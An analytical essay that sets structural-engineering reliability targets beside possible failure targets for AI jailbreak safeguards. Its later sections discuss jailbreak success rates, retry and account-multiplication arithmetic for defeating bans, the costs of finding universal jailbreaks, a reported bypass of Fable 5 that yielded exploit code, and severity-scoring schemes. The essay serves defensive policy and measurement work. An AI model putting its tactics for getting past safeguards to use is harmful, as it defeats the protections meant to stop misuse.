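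An engineer can check a column against the Eurocode without calculating a probability. Suppose a concrete column in an office carries 40 units of permanent load, 30 from people and furniture, and 10 from wind. With the floor load leading, the factored load is 54 + 45 + 9 = 108. With wind leading, it is 54 + 15 + 31.5 = 100.5, so the first case governs. The Eurocode factor for concrete in compression is 1.5, so the column needs a characteristic strength of at least 108 × 1.5 = 162.

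Engineers check separately that a structure will remain fit for normal use. For irreversible damage such as permanent cracking, EN 1990 gives a target β of 1.5 over 50 years, which means about a 7% chance of such damage in that time. The engineer sets the load factors to 1, calculates the sagging or crack width, and compares it with a limit that the client may help choose.

### What a 50-year load means

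Codes usually define wind and snow loads by a return period. A load with a 50-year return period has a 2% chance of being exceeded in any given year. Over 50 years, a building therefore has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of meeting a heavier load at least once. The rest of the safety has to come from the partial factors and from the cautious choice of strength.

How much safety a factor adds depends on how much the load varies. Engineers often describe yearly extremes with the Gumbel distribution, which has a longer upper tail than the bell curve. If the standard deviation of the yearly maximum is 20% of its mean, multiplying the 50-year load by 1.5 gives a load with a return period of about 6,400 years. The chance of exceeding that load within 50 years is under 1%.

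Snow load is much more variable. *Calibrating Partial Factors* (Nadolski, Rózsás and Sýkora, 2019) gives the standard deviation of the yearly maximum on the ground as 48% to 62% of the mean for Central European conditions. At 50%, the same factor of 1.5 gives a design load with a return period of only about 940 years, which has a 5% chance of being exceeded within 50 years. Under EN 1990, that chance is supposed to be about 0.4%.

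A single factor for all variable loads therefore can't protect equally against all of them. Some codes partly compensate for this in ways users won't notice. Croce, Formichi and Landi report in *Target reliability of alternative fundamental combinations in Eurocode EN1990* that code writers often deliberately set the snow loads on their maps higher than the weather records imply.

### Calibrating the factors

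Engineers used safety factors long before they had reliability targets. A designer might keep the stress in steel below 60% of the stress at which it yields, which implies a safety factor of 5/3. According to NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective by the engineer Bruce Ellingwood, no one knew what risk of failure this left. The people who wrote the standard had chosen the figure by judgment.

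Such a factor could also mislead. A 1980 report from the National Bureau of Standards, the American government laboratory that later became NIST, gives the example of a structure whose weight compresses its base at 400 pounds per square inch while wind pulls on one side of the base at 500. The net pull is 100, and the material breaks at 200, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind load rises by 20%, its pull reaches 600 and the net pull 200, and the structure fails. According to the report, others had blamed this weakness for the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

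Ellingwood, Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell wrote the report, *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*. A58 was the national load standard, now called ASCE 7. They first computed the reliability index of typical beams, columns, walls and welds that met the 1979 standards, in steel, concrete, masonry, aluminium and timber. The average index was about 3.0 for members carrying permanent loads with floor loads or snow, 2.5 for combinations that included wind, and 1.75 for those that included earthquakes.

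They then looked for load factors that would reproduce these levels more evenly. Three of their combinations, with D for permanent load, L for floor load and W for wind, were

1.2D + 1.6L

1.2D + 1.3W + 0.5L

0.9D − 1.3W

The last deals with the cooling tower problem by reducing the helpful weight and increasing the harmful wind. In the example, the weight becomes 0.9 × 400 = 360 and the wind becomes 1.3 × 500 = 650, which leaves a net pull of 290, so the structure fails the check, as it should.

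Finally, Ellingwood and his colleagues drew charts from which the committees for steel, concrete and other materials could choose their own strength factors and, if they wished, their own β. The load factors had to be the same for all materials because one building may combine several. Ellingwood and his colleagues knew that calculating them separately for each material would have given different values, but they thought that different load factors would confuse design offices.

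The calculation also showed an inconsistency that the old safety factors had hidden. Taken at face value, an index of 1.75 means a failure probability of 4%, compared with about 0.1% for an index of 3.0. The four did not raise the earthquake and wind levels. They left the profession to show that its simplified wind and earthquake calculations were already cautious enough, show that other loads had more safety than they needed, justify the difference, or remove it. The new factors entered the national standard in 1982, and NIST credits the work with influencing codes in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe.

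Later calibrations replace some of this judgment with an explicit score. Nadolski and his co-authors design a steel member that only just satisfies a trial set of factors, and repeat this for snow, floor and wind loads and for nine ratios of variable to total load. They compute β for each case, square its difference from the target and add up the squares, giving more weight to common cases. A computer then adjusts the factors to minimise the total. They also tried a score that penalises a shortfall in β more than an excess, which makes sense if unsafe buildings are worse than overbuilt ones. With the factors recommended in the Eurocodes, their steel members fell short of the reliability target in EN 1990.

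Köhler and colleagues used the same kind of score for the recalibration that halved the scatter in their results. It lowered the factor for permanent loads from 1.35 to 1.19 and raised the factor of 1.5 for variable loads to 1.60 for floors, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. Concrete beams carry 40% of the weight in the score and aluminium ones 1.7%, so a slightly better result for concrete can outweigh a poor one for aluminium. A committee that cared about the worst case would need to set a minimum reliability for every type of member as well as seeking a good average.

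### How far national choices moved the result

Each country that uses the Eurocodes can change many of the codes' values, including the partial factors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) examined the effect on safety. In *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs* (NDPs are nationally determined parameters), Markova, Sousa and colleagues collected the choices of 20 countries and applied them to beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls in different materials, for buildings from homes to concert halls.

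With variable loads making up 40% of the total, β ranged from 2.9 to 6.8. The lowest value was for a Latvian floor slab of steel and concrete in a theatre or cinema, and the highest was for a British masonry wall in a sports facility. Members in most common types of building met the European target, but some fell below it, including composite, steel and timber members in certain public buildings. The values that the Eurocodes suggest also missed the target in places, so the study recommended analysing them further.

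Part of the variation comes from the choice of load rule. Croce and colleagues looked at the rules in 24 national annexes, the documents that record each country's choices. Thirteen countries had adopted the most cautious rule, five had adopted a less cautious one, and five let the designer choose between the two. One had adopted the third rule, which Croce and colleagues consider unacceptable for structures that carry mainly permanent loads. They see only weak economic arguments for it.

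Falling below the European figure can be deliberate. Denmark's own target for ordinary buildings corresponds to a β of about 3.3 over 50 years, so a Danish member with a β of 3.5 meets the Danish target but not the European recommendation. Markova and colleagues add that a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members, and they judge the general level of safety to be good. Still, countries had shared a published target for years while their rules produced results both above and below it. An engineer applying those rules could not have noticed, since β does not appear in them. The differences showed only in a separate calculation that used the same assumptions for every country.

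### Who checks what

The code itself is reviewed before anyone uses it, and reviewers can examine the target, the data and the calibration together. The A58 committee included researchers, building officials, companies and trade associations, and a new load rule had to go through public comment and a ballot. *Current Safety Acceptance Criteria in Codes and Standards* argues that committees should also revisit their acceptance criteria periodically.

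For individual projects, EN 1990 suggests checks that become more independent as the consequences of failure grow.

| Consequences of failure | Check of the design | Inspection on site |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The designer checks their own work | The builder inspects their own work |
| Medium | Someone else in the organisation checks it | The organisation inspects under its own procedures |
| High | A different organisation checks it | A third party inspects |

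These checks are meant to catch gross errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or missing reinforcement. For the highest class, EN 1990 also allows designers to multiply unfavourable loads by 1.1, but other measures, such as closer supervision, are normally preferred. That preference is sensible because designing for 10% more load does little to protect a building if its reinforcement is missing.

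The standard also lets designers use a lower material factor if inspection is stricter than required, because better inspection narrows the spread of strengths and a smaller factor then gives the same reliability. The savings in material can partly offset the cost of the stricter inspection.

In most countries a public authority must also grant a permit before building starts. Officials can refuse drawings that break the code, and they often visit the site. They check compliance with the rules but don't estimate how likely the finished building is to collapse. That probability is too small to measure by watching one building.

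Investigations after failures test the assumptions behind the earlier checks. In the 1970s, National Bureau of Standards staff studied the damage from the 1971 San Fernando earthquake and the snow and rain loads that preceded the 1978 collapse of an arena roof in Hartford, Connecticut. According to NIST's retrospective, these and other investigations exposed deficiencies in the codes and showed the need for better design against natural hazards. There were far too few failures to confirm a failure rate, but a single collapse can show that a code specifies the wrong snow load or omits a way that a structure can fail.

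### Why the probabilities are called notional

EN 1990 calls its failure probabilities notional, meaning they are used to calibrate codes and compare structures and need not match real failure rates. One reason is that they depend on the analyst's assumptions. Croce and colleagues computed the reliability of the same two-storey steel frame with three different distributions for wind speed, and the one with the heaviest tail gave a significantly lower reliability index than the other two. The British wall's index of 6.8 implies a failure probability of about 5 in a trillion over 50 years. No one has evidence for a probability that low, and a bricklayer's mistake must be far more likely.

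Human error is the other main reason. The JCSS targets rely on quality assurance to prevent gross errors. But Love and colleagues (2011), citing a 1976 survey by Matousek and Schneider, report that such errors can cause 80% to 90% of failures in buildings, bridges and other civil engineering structures. The Bragg Report, a British inquiry into the collapse of temporary works, similarly found hardly any failures that were beyond the technology of the time. If these findings are typical, the calculation leaves out the causes of most structural failures.

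Even so, real collapses are on average less frequent than the calculations suggest. *Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* compares observed collapse rates from different countries with calculated failure probabilities and finds that the calculated values are larger overall, with an unusually wide spread. A 2003 study at Ohio State University put serious building failures in the United States at about 20 a year. With some 110 million buildings, that is a rough rate of 2 in 10 million a year, below the EN 1990 target of 1.3 in a million and the JCSS target of 1 in 100,000.

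Such comparisons can only be rough. Most of those American buildings are low-rise houses, many of which were not individually designed by an engineer. The count also covers serious failures of whole buildings, while many code targets apply to single members, and a building can survive the failure of a member. Designers also tend to round sizes up, and code writers leave hidden margins such as the raised snow loads.

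If these two findings hold, so that observed collapses are no more frequent than calculated ones and errors cause 80% to 90% of them, then failures from bad luck with loads and materials happen at most a fifth to a tenth as often as calculated. The calculation would overestimate these risks while leaving out the larger risk from errors. Because the survey of causes is 50 years old and covers different structures from the collapse data, this comparison indicates the direction of the discrepancy more than its size.

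Several developing countries are an exception to this average, with high collapse rates that researchers often blame on human error and lack of training. If they are right, a modern code does much less for safety there, because its target assumes competent design and construction. Structures designed to the same β can collapse at very different rates depending on who checks the work.

### What the number is good for

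A target that doesn't predict collapses can still make designs more consistent. It gives a committee a common scale for comparing the safety of a timber roof under snow with that of a concrete floor under furniture. The JRC results show that the Eurocodes have achieved this consistency only in part. Measuring the inconsistency between Latvian slabs and British walls still required an index that could be computed for both.

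A numerical target also helps committees revise the codes. When new data on snow arrive, committees can add the data to the model, recompute β and see which factor to change and by roughly how much. JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) sets out the probabilistic models, target levels and calibration methods behind the second generation of the codes, so other engineers can repeat the work. Under the older approach, people who disagreed over whether a safety factor should be 1.6 or 1.7 had only their judgment to go on. Committees still use judgment, as the American decision to leave earthquake safety at 1.75 shows, but critics can see where they used it.

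Excluding human error also has a benefit, provided that someone else is responsible for dealing with it. Engineers know that β covers variation in loads and materials, and that a separate system of checking and inspection has to cover mistakes. The same division would suit an AI safeguard. A developer could state a miss rate for the safeguard as tested, but that rate would not cover a classifier switched off by accident or a product running on an unprotected copy of the model. The developer would need separate controls for such mistakes and would have to publish them alongside the miss rate, because the collapse data suggest that a target without such controls gives little protection.

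## Deciding what counts as a safeguard failure

A target failure probability must specify which event counts as a failure and the unit it is measured over, such as a year. Even structural codes differ on the event, with some defining it as the failure of a member and others as the failure of a structure. For an AI safeguard, "one failure in 1,000" could mean one harmful answer per 1,000 harmful requests, one jailbreak per 1,000 hours of attack, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year. A safeguard could meet any one of these targets and miss the other two.

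If every jailbreak counted as a failure, no model could meet the target. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A usable target has to count something narrower, and there are three main candidates.

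| Failure measure | Who can measure it | How quickly | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests answered | Anyone with access to the model and a set of harmful requests | Hours or days | Repeated tries, reuse of jailbreaks, how much the answers help |
| Universal jailbreaks found per unit of attacker effort | Skilled red teams inside or outside the company | Hours for a weak safeguard, months for a strong one | The number of attackers, narrower jailbreaks, the harm that follows |
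| Added expected harm per year | The developer, with outside experts | Weeks or months, and only as an estimate | Any route to harm missing from the model |

### Rates per request and repeated tries

SecureBio measured failures per request and found that GPT-6 Astra missed 17.1% of harmful requests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests kept by the AI security company Gray Swan, also gives a rate of this kind. For each of 54 models, it lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

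These percentages are useful for comparing models, but they understate an attacker's chances because an attacker can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose p is 1 in 20, the rate that the developer xAI has used as a limit.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
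| 14 | 51% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

A person could make 59 tries in an afternoon, and a program could make them in minutes. When p is small, halving it only doubles the number of tries an attacker needs. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p tries, which is 12 at Neon's rate and 50 at Astra's. The attacker would need about four times as long at Astra's rate, possibly still less than an hour. To limit someone who makes 10,000 tries to a 5% chance of success, p would have to be about 5 in a million.

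Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. A model that always answered one harmful request in 20 and always refused the other 19 would still have an average rate of 5%, but repeating a refused request would gain the attacker nothing. Account bans also make each further attempt harder.

The more serious error is to underestimate the attacker, who can reuse a jailbreak after finding it. If each try independently has a 1 in 20 chance of success, getting 100 harmful answers takes about 2,000 tries. But if the attacker finds a jailbreak after 59 tries, and it works three times in four, the 100 answers take only about 133 more tries. A second attacker who copies the jailbreak from a forum can skip the search.

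A rate per request also depends on which requests the tester chose. SecureBio tested biology requests and Gray Swan tested chemistry requests, on different versions of Astra, so the fall from 17.1% to 1.4% doesn't show whether OpenAI's safeguards improved. A developer could meet a target by testing on requests that its classifier already recognises.

### Effort per universal jailbreak

One reusable jailbreak can do more damage than many isolated harmful answers. A target could therefore count universal jailbreaks found per unit of the attacker's time or money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures the money needed to find one. FAR.AI's staff built a toolkit that automatically combines known kinds of attack, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more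 than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and calculated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find one.

FAR.AI's toolkit needed $58 to find an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, and $24 to find one that worked for cyberattacks alone. It also broke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These prices assume a low-effort attacker. On some models, expert attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also warns that its prices measure how hard an attack is to find with its own tools, and that failing to break a model does not certify it as secure.

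The effort needed to break a safeguard is a better measure of its strength than the failure rate per request, because it accounts for attackers trying repeatedly and learning as they go. But strong safeguards are slow and expensive to test this way. To show that a jailbreak takes 1,000 hours to find, a red team has to spend at least about 1,000 hours looking.

The result can also go out of date quickly. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares a January 2026 result with two later developments. In January, Cunningham and colleagues reported 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, developed a stronger automated attack, and in April its testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.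 The safeguards were different, so the new attack may explain only part of the gap, but a developer that relied on January's figure in April would have been relying on a test that didn't include the strongest known attack.

"Universal" needs a definition too. FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters falls between Cunningham and colleagues' definition and Clymer and colleagues' stricter one. According to CNAS, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. Yet Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, from June 2026, says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true if AISI's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. Anyone setting a target would therefore have to specify what share of requests a jailbreak must unlock,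 in which domain and over what length of task.

### Added harm per year

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer who argues that the expected large-scale harm from its safeguarded model is below a threshold, which could be set in deaths or financial damage per year. The developer estimates the risk with the model on the market, subtracts the risk that would exist without it, and compares the difference with the threshold. The estimates come from an "uplift model" that combines red-team results with experts' judgments about how attackers behave.

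Unlike the other two, this measure reflects that a thousand attackers are more dangerous than one and that help people could easily get elsewhere adds little harm. It is also the only one of the three that a government could weigh against a model's benefits.

Its weakness is that nobody can observe it directly. Large attacks are too rare for anyone to measure a failure rate, so the result depends on judgments about how many people would attempt one and how long they would persist. Clymer and colleagues' example covers only one route to harm, and only attackers who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer has to argue separately that other routes and more capable attackers add no risk. It also has to keep updating the estimate after release, and fix the safeguards or restrict access before the forecast exceeds the threshold. The example allows a month to make these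 changes, which Clymer and colleagues call an arbitrary stand-in for the time a real developer would need.

Structural failure probabilities are notional too, but engineers who use the same code compute them from similar assumptions. AI developers have no common method. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to ask what rigorous quantitative risk modelling should look like, but their paper, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, is an agenda of open questions. Two competent teams could therefore give the same safeguard very different annual failure probabilities, and an outsider would have no agreed way to choose between them.

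### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was serious enough to justify taking the model off the market. They had no agreed definition of safeguard failure that could settle the disagreement.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave selected partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, for use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. PBS reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with White House officials.

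On June 12 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The White House described the ban as "a last resort" after a warning from "a highly credible trusted partner", according to CEPA, a policy research centre. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published by Semafor, reports a fuller account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks said that officials told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was not a serious risk and refused to fix it. Sacks accused the company of putting continued sales of the product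 ahead of safety. A White House spokesperson called the jailbreak "very serious", according to *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, but the administration published little of its evidence.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that recalling a model for this would set a standard that would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

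Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the demonstration. Anthropic called the behaviour a borderline case, in which the requests fell within the classifier's safety margin.

According to Willison (2026), security researcher Katie Moussouris went further than Anthropic, saying that the requests were ordinary defensive work and that answering them was not a bypass. While the model was still offline, CNAS wrote that the severity was unresolved and criticised the government for having no standing process to assess it.

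The three measures of failure give different results here. No one had found a universal jailbreak, so the safeguards had held by that standard. If weaker models could do the same work, the added harm was close to zero. The failure rate per request depends on whether the requests were harmful. Each answer was a harm the safeguards missed if they were, but if Moussouris was right, the model was correct to answer and blocking the requests would have been false refusals.

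By Anthropic's own rules, "borderline" fits the exploit code less well than it fits the vulnerabilities. Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk uses it means to block in a later description of Fable 5's safeguards, even though security professionals do such work every day. Its strongest argument about the exploit is therefore that other models could produce it. That argument addresses added harm but doesn't settle whether the safeguard worked as intended.

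A source told Albergotti that the government imposed the controls partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. If the source is right, a clear definition of a jailbreak failure would have settled only part of the dispute.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly refuses more routine coding and debugging requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary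 Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Anthropic did not say in its announcement how the 99% compared with any required level, so it gave other developers no standard to aim for. The Miami Herald, citing Politico, reported that the company and the White House had begun drafting a joint risk framework on June 18. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models' capabilities but chose not to publish it.

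### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Jailbreaks differ in severity at least as much as the structural failures that codes sort into consequence classes. After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (none, or informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's level depends on its scores on four axes.

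| Axis | What gives a low score | What gives a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
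| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level if they think the rubric understates the danger, for example when a fix will take a long time or when the jailbreak works in combination with others. They may not lower it, so a developer can't use this discretion to play down a finding, though it can still influence the level through the scores.

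Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbroken model had found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The same finding today would score zero, because the flaw is now public and every scanner detects it. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the Amazon finding would probably also be at or near CJS-0.

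Comparing a bypass with existing tools makes sense for estimating added harm, but it makes the scale a poor measure of how well safeguards work. As other models catch up, the same bypass drops to a lower level even if the safeguard hasn't improved. And if two models can each produce a dangerous exploit when jailbroken, each developer could cite the other's model as proof that its own adds no harm. To prevent this, the scale would need a rule on whether a jailbroken competitor counts as an existing tool. A report could also give two scores, one against current tools and one against a fixed baseline.

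Another difference from a consequence class is that assessors assign a CJS level only after someone has found a jailbreak, whereas engineers know a building's class before construction and use it to set the target. CJS scores also combine consequences with ease of use. Anthropic proposes to use the level to decide how quickly to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, it would begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

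A developer could turn the levels into targets by setting a permitted frequency for each. If, for example, each level were five times as serious as the one below, the permitted frequency should fall fivefold at each step under the optimisation formula for structures. A developer that allowed 25 CJS-1 findings per 10,000 hours of red-teaming would allow 5 at CJS-2, 1 at CJS-3 and 1 per 50,000 hours at CJS-4. The targets have to be set per hour of red-teaming because a yearly target would reward a developer for searching less.

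Critics have so far focused on how people would use the scores. Resilient Cyber compares the draft CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years American federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS score, although research had found that choosing flaws by severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The government has since replaced those rules with a method that gives more weight to circumstances, such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw. The draft scale also omits circumstances, even though the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

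Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the scale that rates their own products, and would prefer that an independent body own it, such as OWASP, a software security foundation. The article's author helped found a competing OWASP scoring project, so the recommendation is not neutral, but outside testers describe a related problem. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by Gleave and co-authors, reports that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers.

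CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and judge their severity on four axes. These axes partly overlap with Anthropic's. The main addition is depth, which separates jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through an agent's long task. This distinction matters for cyberattacks, which usually take many steps.

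In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a rating system in the style of CVSS. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the system covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

### Which event for which decision

Engineers who change a classifier need to know the same day whether it has become better or worse. The share of harmful requests answered is a suitable measure for this, provided that they test both versions on the same requests and attacks and also track false refusals. The measure's faults matter less in a comparison because they affect both versions in roughly the same way. But a published target based on it would overstate the protection, since the public would read "1 in 20" as an attacker's chance of success.

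For public reporting, effort per universal jailbreak is the best of the three. Outsiders can repeat the test, as FAR.AI's comparison shows, and dollars or hours are easy to understand. A developer should publish the figure with the definition of "universal", the domain and the attacker's resources. It should also list the narrower jailbreaks it knows of, by severity level, without details that would help attackers. Someone other than the developer should assign the levels, or at least check them.

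Decisions to release or withdraw a model should depend on added harm, because safeguards exist to limit it. But estimates of added harm are too uncertain to serve as a pass mark by themselves. A developer could do as structural codes do and derive from the harm target a simpler requirement that testers can check, such as a minimum number of hours needed to find a universal jailbreak.

By these standards, Amazon's report was enough reason for engineers to investigate Fable 5's classifier, and it belonged in a public list of known weaknesses. It could have justified withdrawing the model only if the bypass gave attackers something they could not already get elsewhere. Anthropic published tests of this, and the government published no evidence to the contrary.

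## Stating which attacker the safeguard must withstand

How long it takes to find a universal jailbreak depends on who is looking. In April 2026, AISI's testers found one for GPT-5.5 within six hours. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports that FAR.AI tried 1,500 prepared attacks on the same model about two months later and found none. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards in between, but FAR.AI's attacks also followed fixed scripts, while skilled testers can change their approach when an attack fails.

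Structural codes state a design load. An engineer must show that a roof can hold the snow load mapped for its location, but not every possible snowfall. For an AI safeguard, the equivalent is a written description of the attacker it must withstand. Without one, "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" could refer to 1,000 hours of work by students or by the world's best specialists.

### What the description has to fix

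| Attribute | What to state |
|---|---|
| Skill | Training in the harmful field and, separately, experience in breaking safeguards |
| Money | The budget for using the model, opening accounts and buying tools |
| Time | Working hours, and the weeks or months over which they fall |
| Accounts | How many, whether the developer has verified them, and how fast the attacker can replace banned ones |
| Tools | Attack software, help from other AI models, and whether the attacker can run the model on their own computers |
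| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the safeguards |

The attacker description needs separate entries for biological skill and jailbreaking skill, because a trained biologist may know nothing about jailbreaks and a jailbreak specialist may be unable to use the model's answers. Industry guidance has concentrated on biological skill. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) asks whether a model reduces the expertise, resources or time that low-skill actors need to create biological threats. That is a reasonable way to decide when a model needs safeguards, but it doesn't specify how good those actors are at jailbreaking.

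The second kind of skill varies widely. Gray Swan held a public contest in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break about two dozen models. On average, each person made about 1,260 attempts, and 2.8% of attempts succeeded. Only 1,179 people, about one in four, succeeded at least once. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, almost anyone who made 1,260 attempts would have done so. Some of the others probably gave up early, but a few very productive attackers must also have raised the average success rate.

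The attacker's patience also matters. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four refused the testers at first, then gave them information that the GAO judged viable for planning attacks. An assumed attacker who gives up after one refusal would therefore be too weak. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at AISI, says that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. A safeguard that takes 7 hours to break stops an attacker who has only an evening to spend, but not one who has a week.

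The number of accounts can matter more than the number of hours. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the developer bans an account after 20 attempts. A person with one account has about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban. With 50 accounts, the same person gets 1,000 attempts and about a 63% chance. A developer who doesn't specify how many accounts the attacker has could honestly report either probability.

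An attacker's tools include their means of access to the model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) assumes a "motivated actor" for its safety index. That label is vague, but the test conditions specify the attacker's access. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tested closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever safeguards those services have. It ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers, because an attacker could do the same and avoid both the developer's classifiers and account bans.

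Cryptographers assume that the enemy knows everything about a system except the secret key. AI developers have good reason to assume nearly as much. Anthropic has published how its classifiers are arranged, so it would make little sense for Anthropic to test them against an attacker who had never heard of them.

The attributes also have to describe one plausible attacker, since money can buy skill and tools can replace it. One such profile is the UK safety case's novice with under $30,000, and a developer could use several profiles. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, sketches "safeguard levels" that would show which threat actors a deployment's safeguards are adequate against. It also recommends judging each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model may have weaker safeguards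 on one platform than on another, and attackers will look for the weaker one.

### Why past attacks do not give a frequency

Engineers estimate a design load's return period from weather records. Someone would need to estimate how often the assumed kind of attacker attacks in order to assign a return period there too.

The US Department of Homeland Security tried something similar for bioterrorism. In 2006 it ranked 28 biological agents by risk using an event tree, a diagram that divides an attack into steps and gives each branch a probability. Some branches depended on chance, such as whether a release would work. Others were the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to use, and experts supplied probabilities for those too.

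*Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008), a review by a US National Research Council committee, advised the department to correct the assessment's faults before basing decisions on it. A central objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' decisions as chance events with fixed probabilities. The review argued that terrorists respond to defences, so analysts should derive terrorists' choices from their aims and information.

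The same year, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made a broader argument in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. The formula multiplies the probability of an attack (threat), the probability that it succeeds (vulnerability) and the damage it does (consequence). Cox objected that this ignores correlations between the three. An attacker who learns that a target is weak is more likely to attack it, so changing the vulnerability also changes the threat.

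Attackers may respond to a stronger safeguard by switching to another model, which can cancel its effect on total misuse. Suppose 100 people a year try to misuse one of two equally capable AI models. Eighty choose model A and 20 choose model B, and half succeed at each, which makes 50 successes. A's developer then improves its safeguards so that only one attacker in ten succeeds. If the attackers divide as before, successes fall to 18 (8 at A and 10 at B). But if they all hear about the improvement and go to B, there are 50 successes again. A forecast based on the old split would have wrongly predicted a 64% fall.

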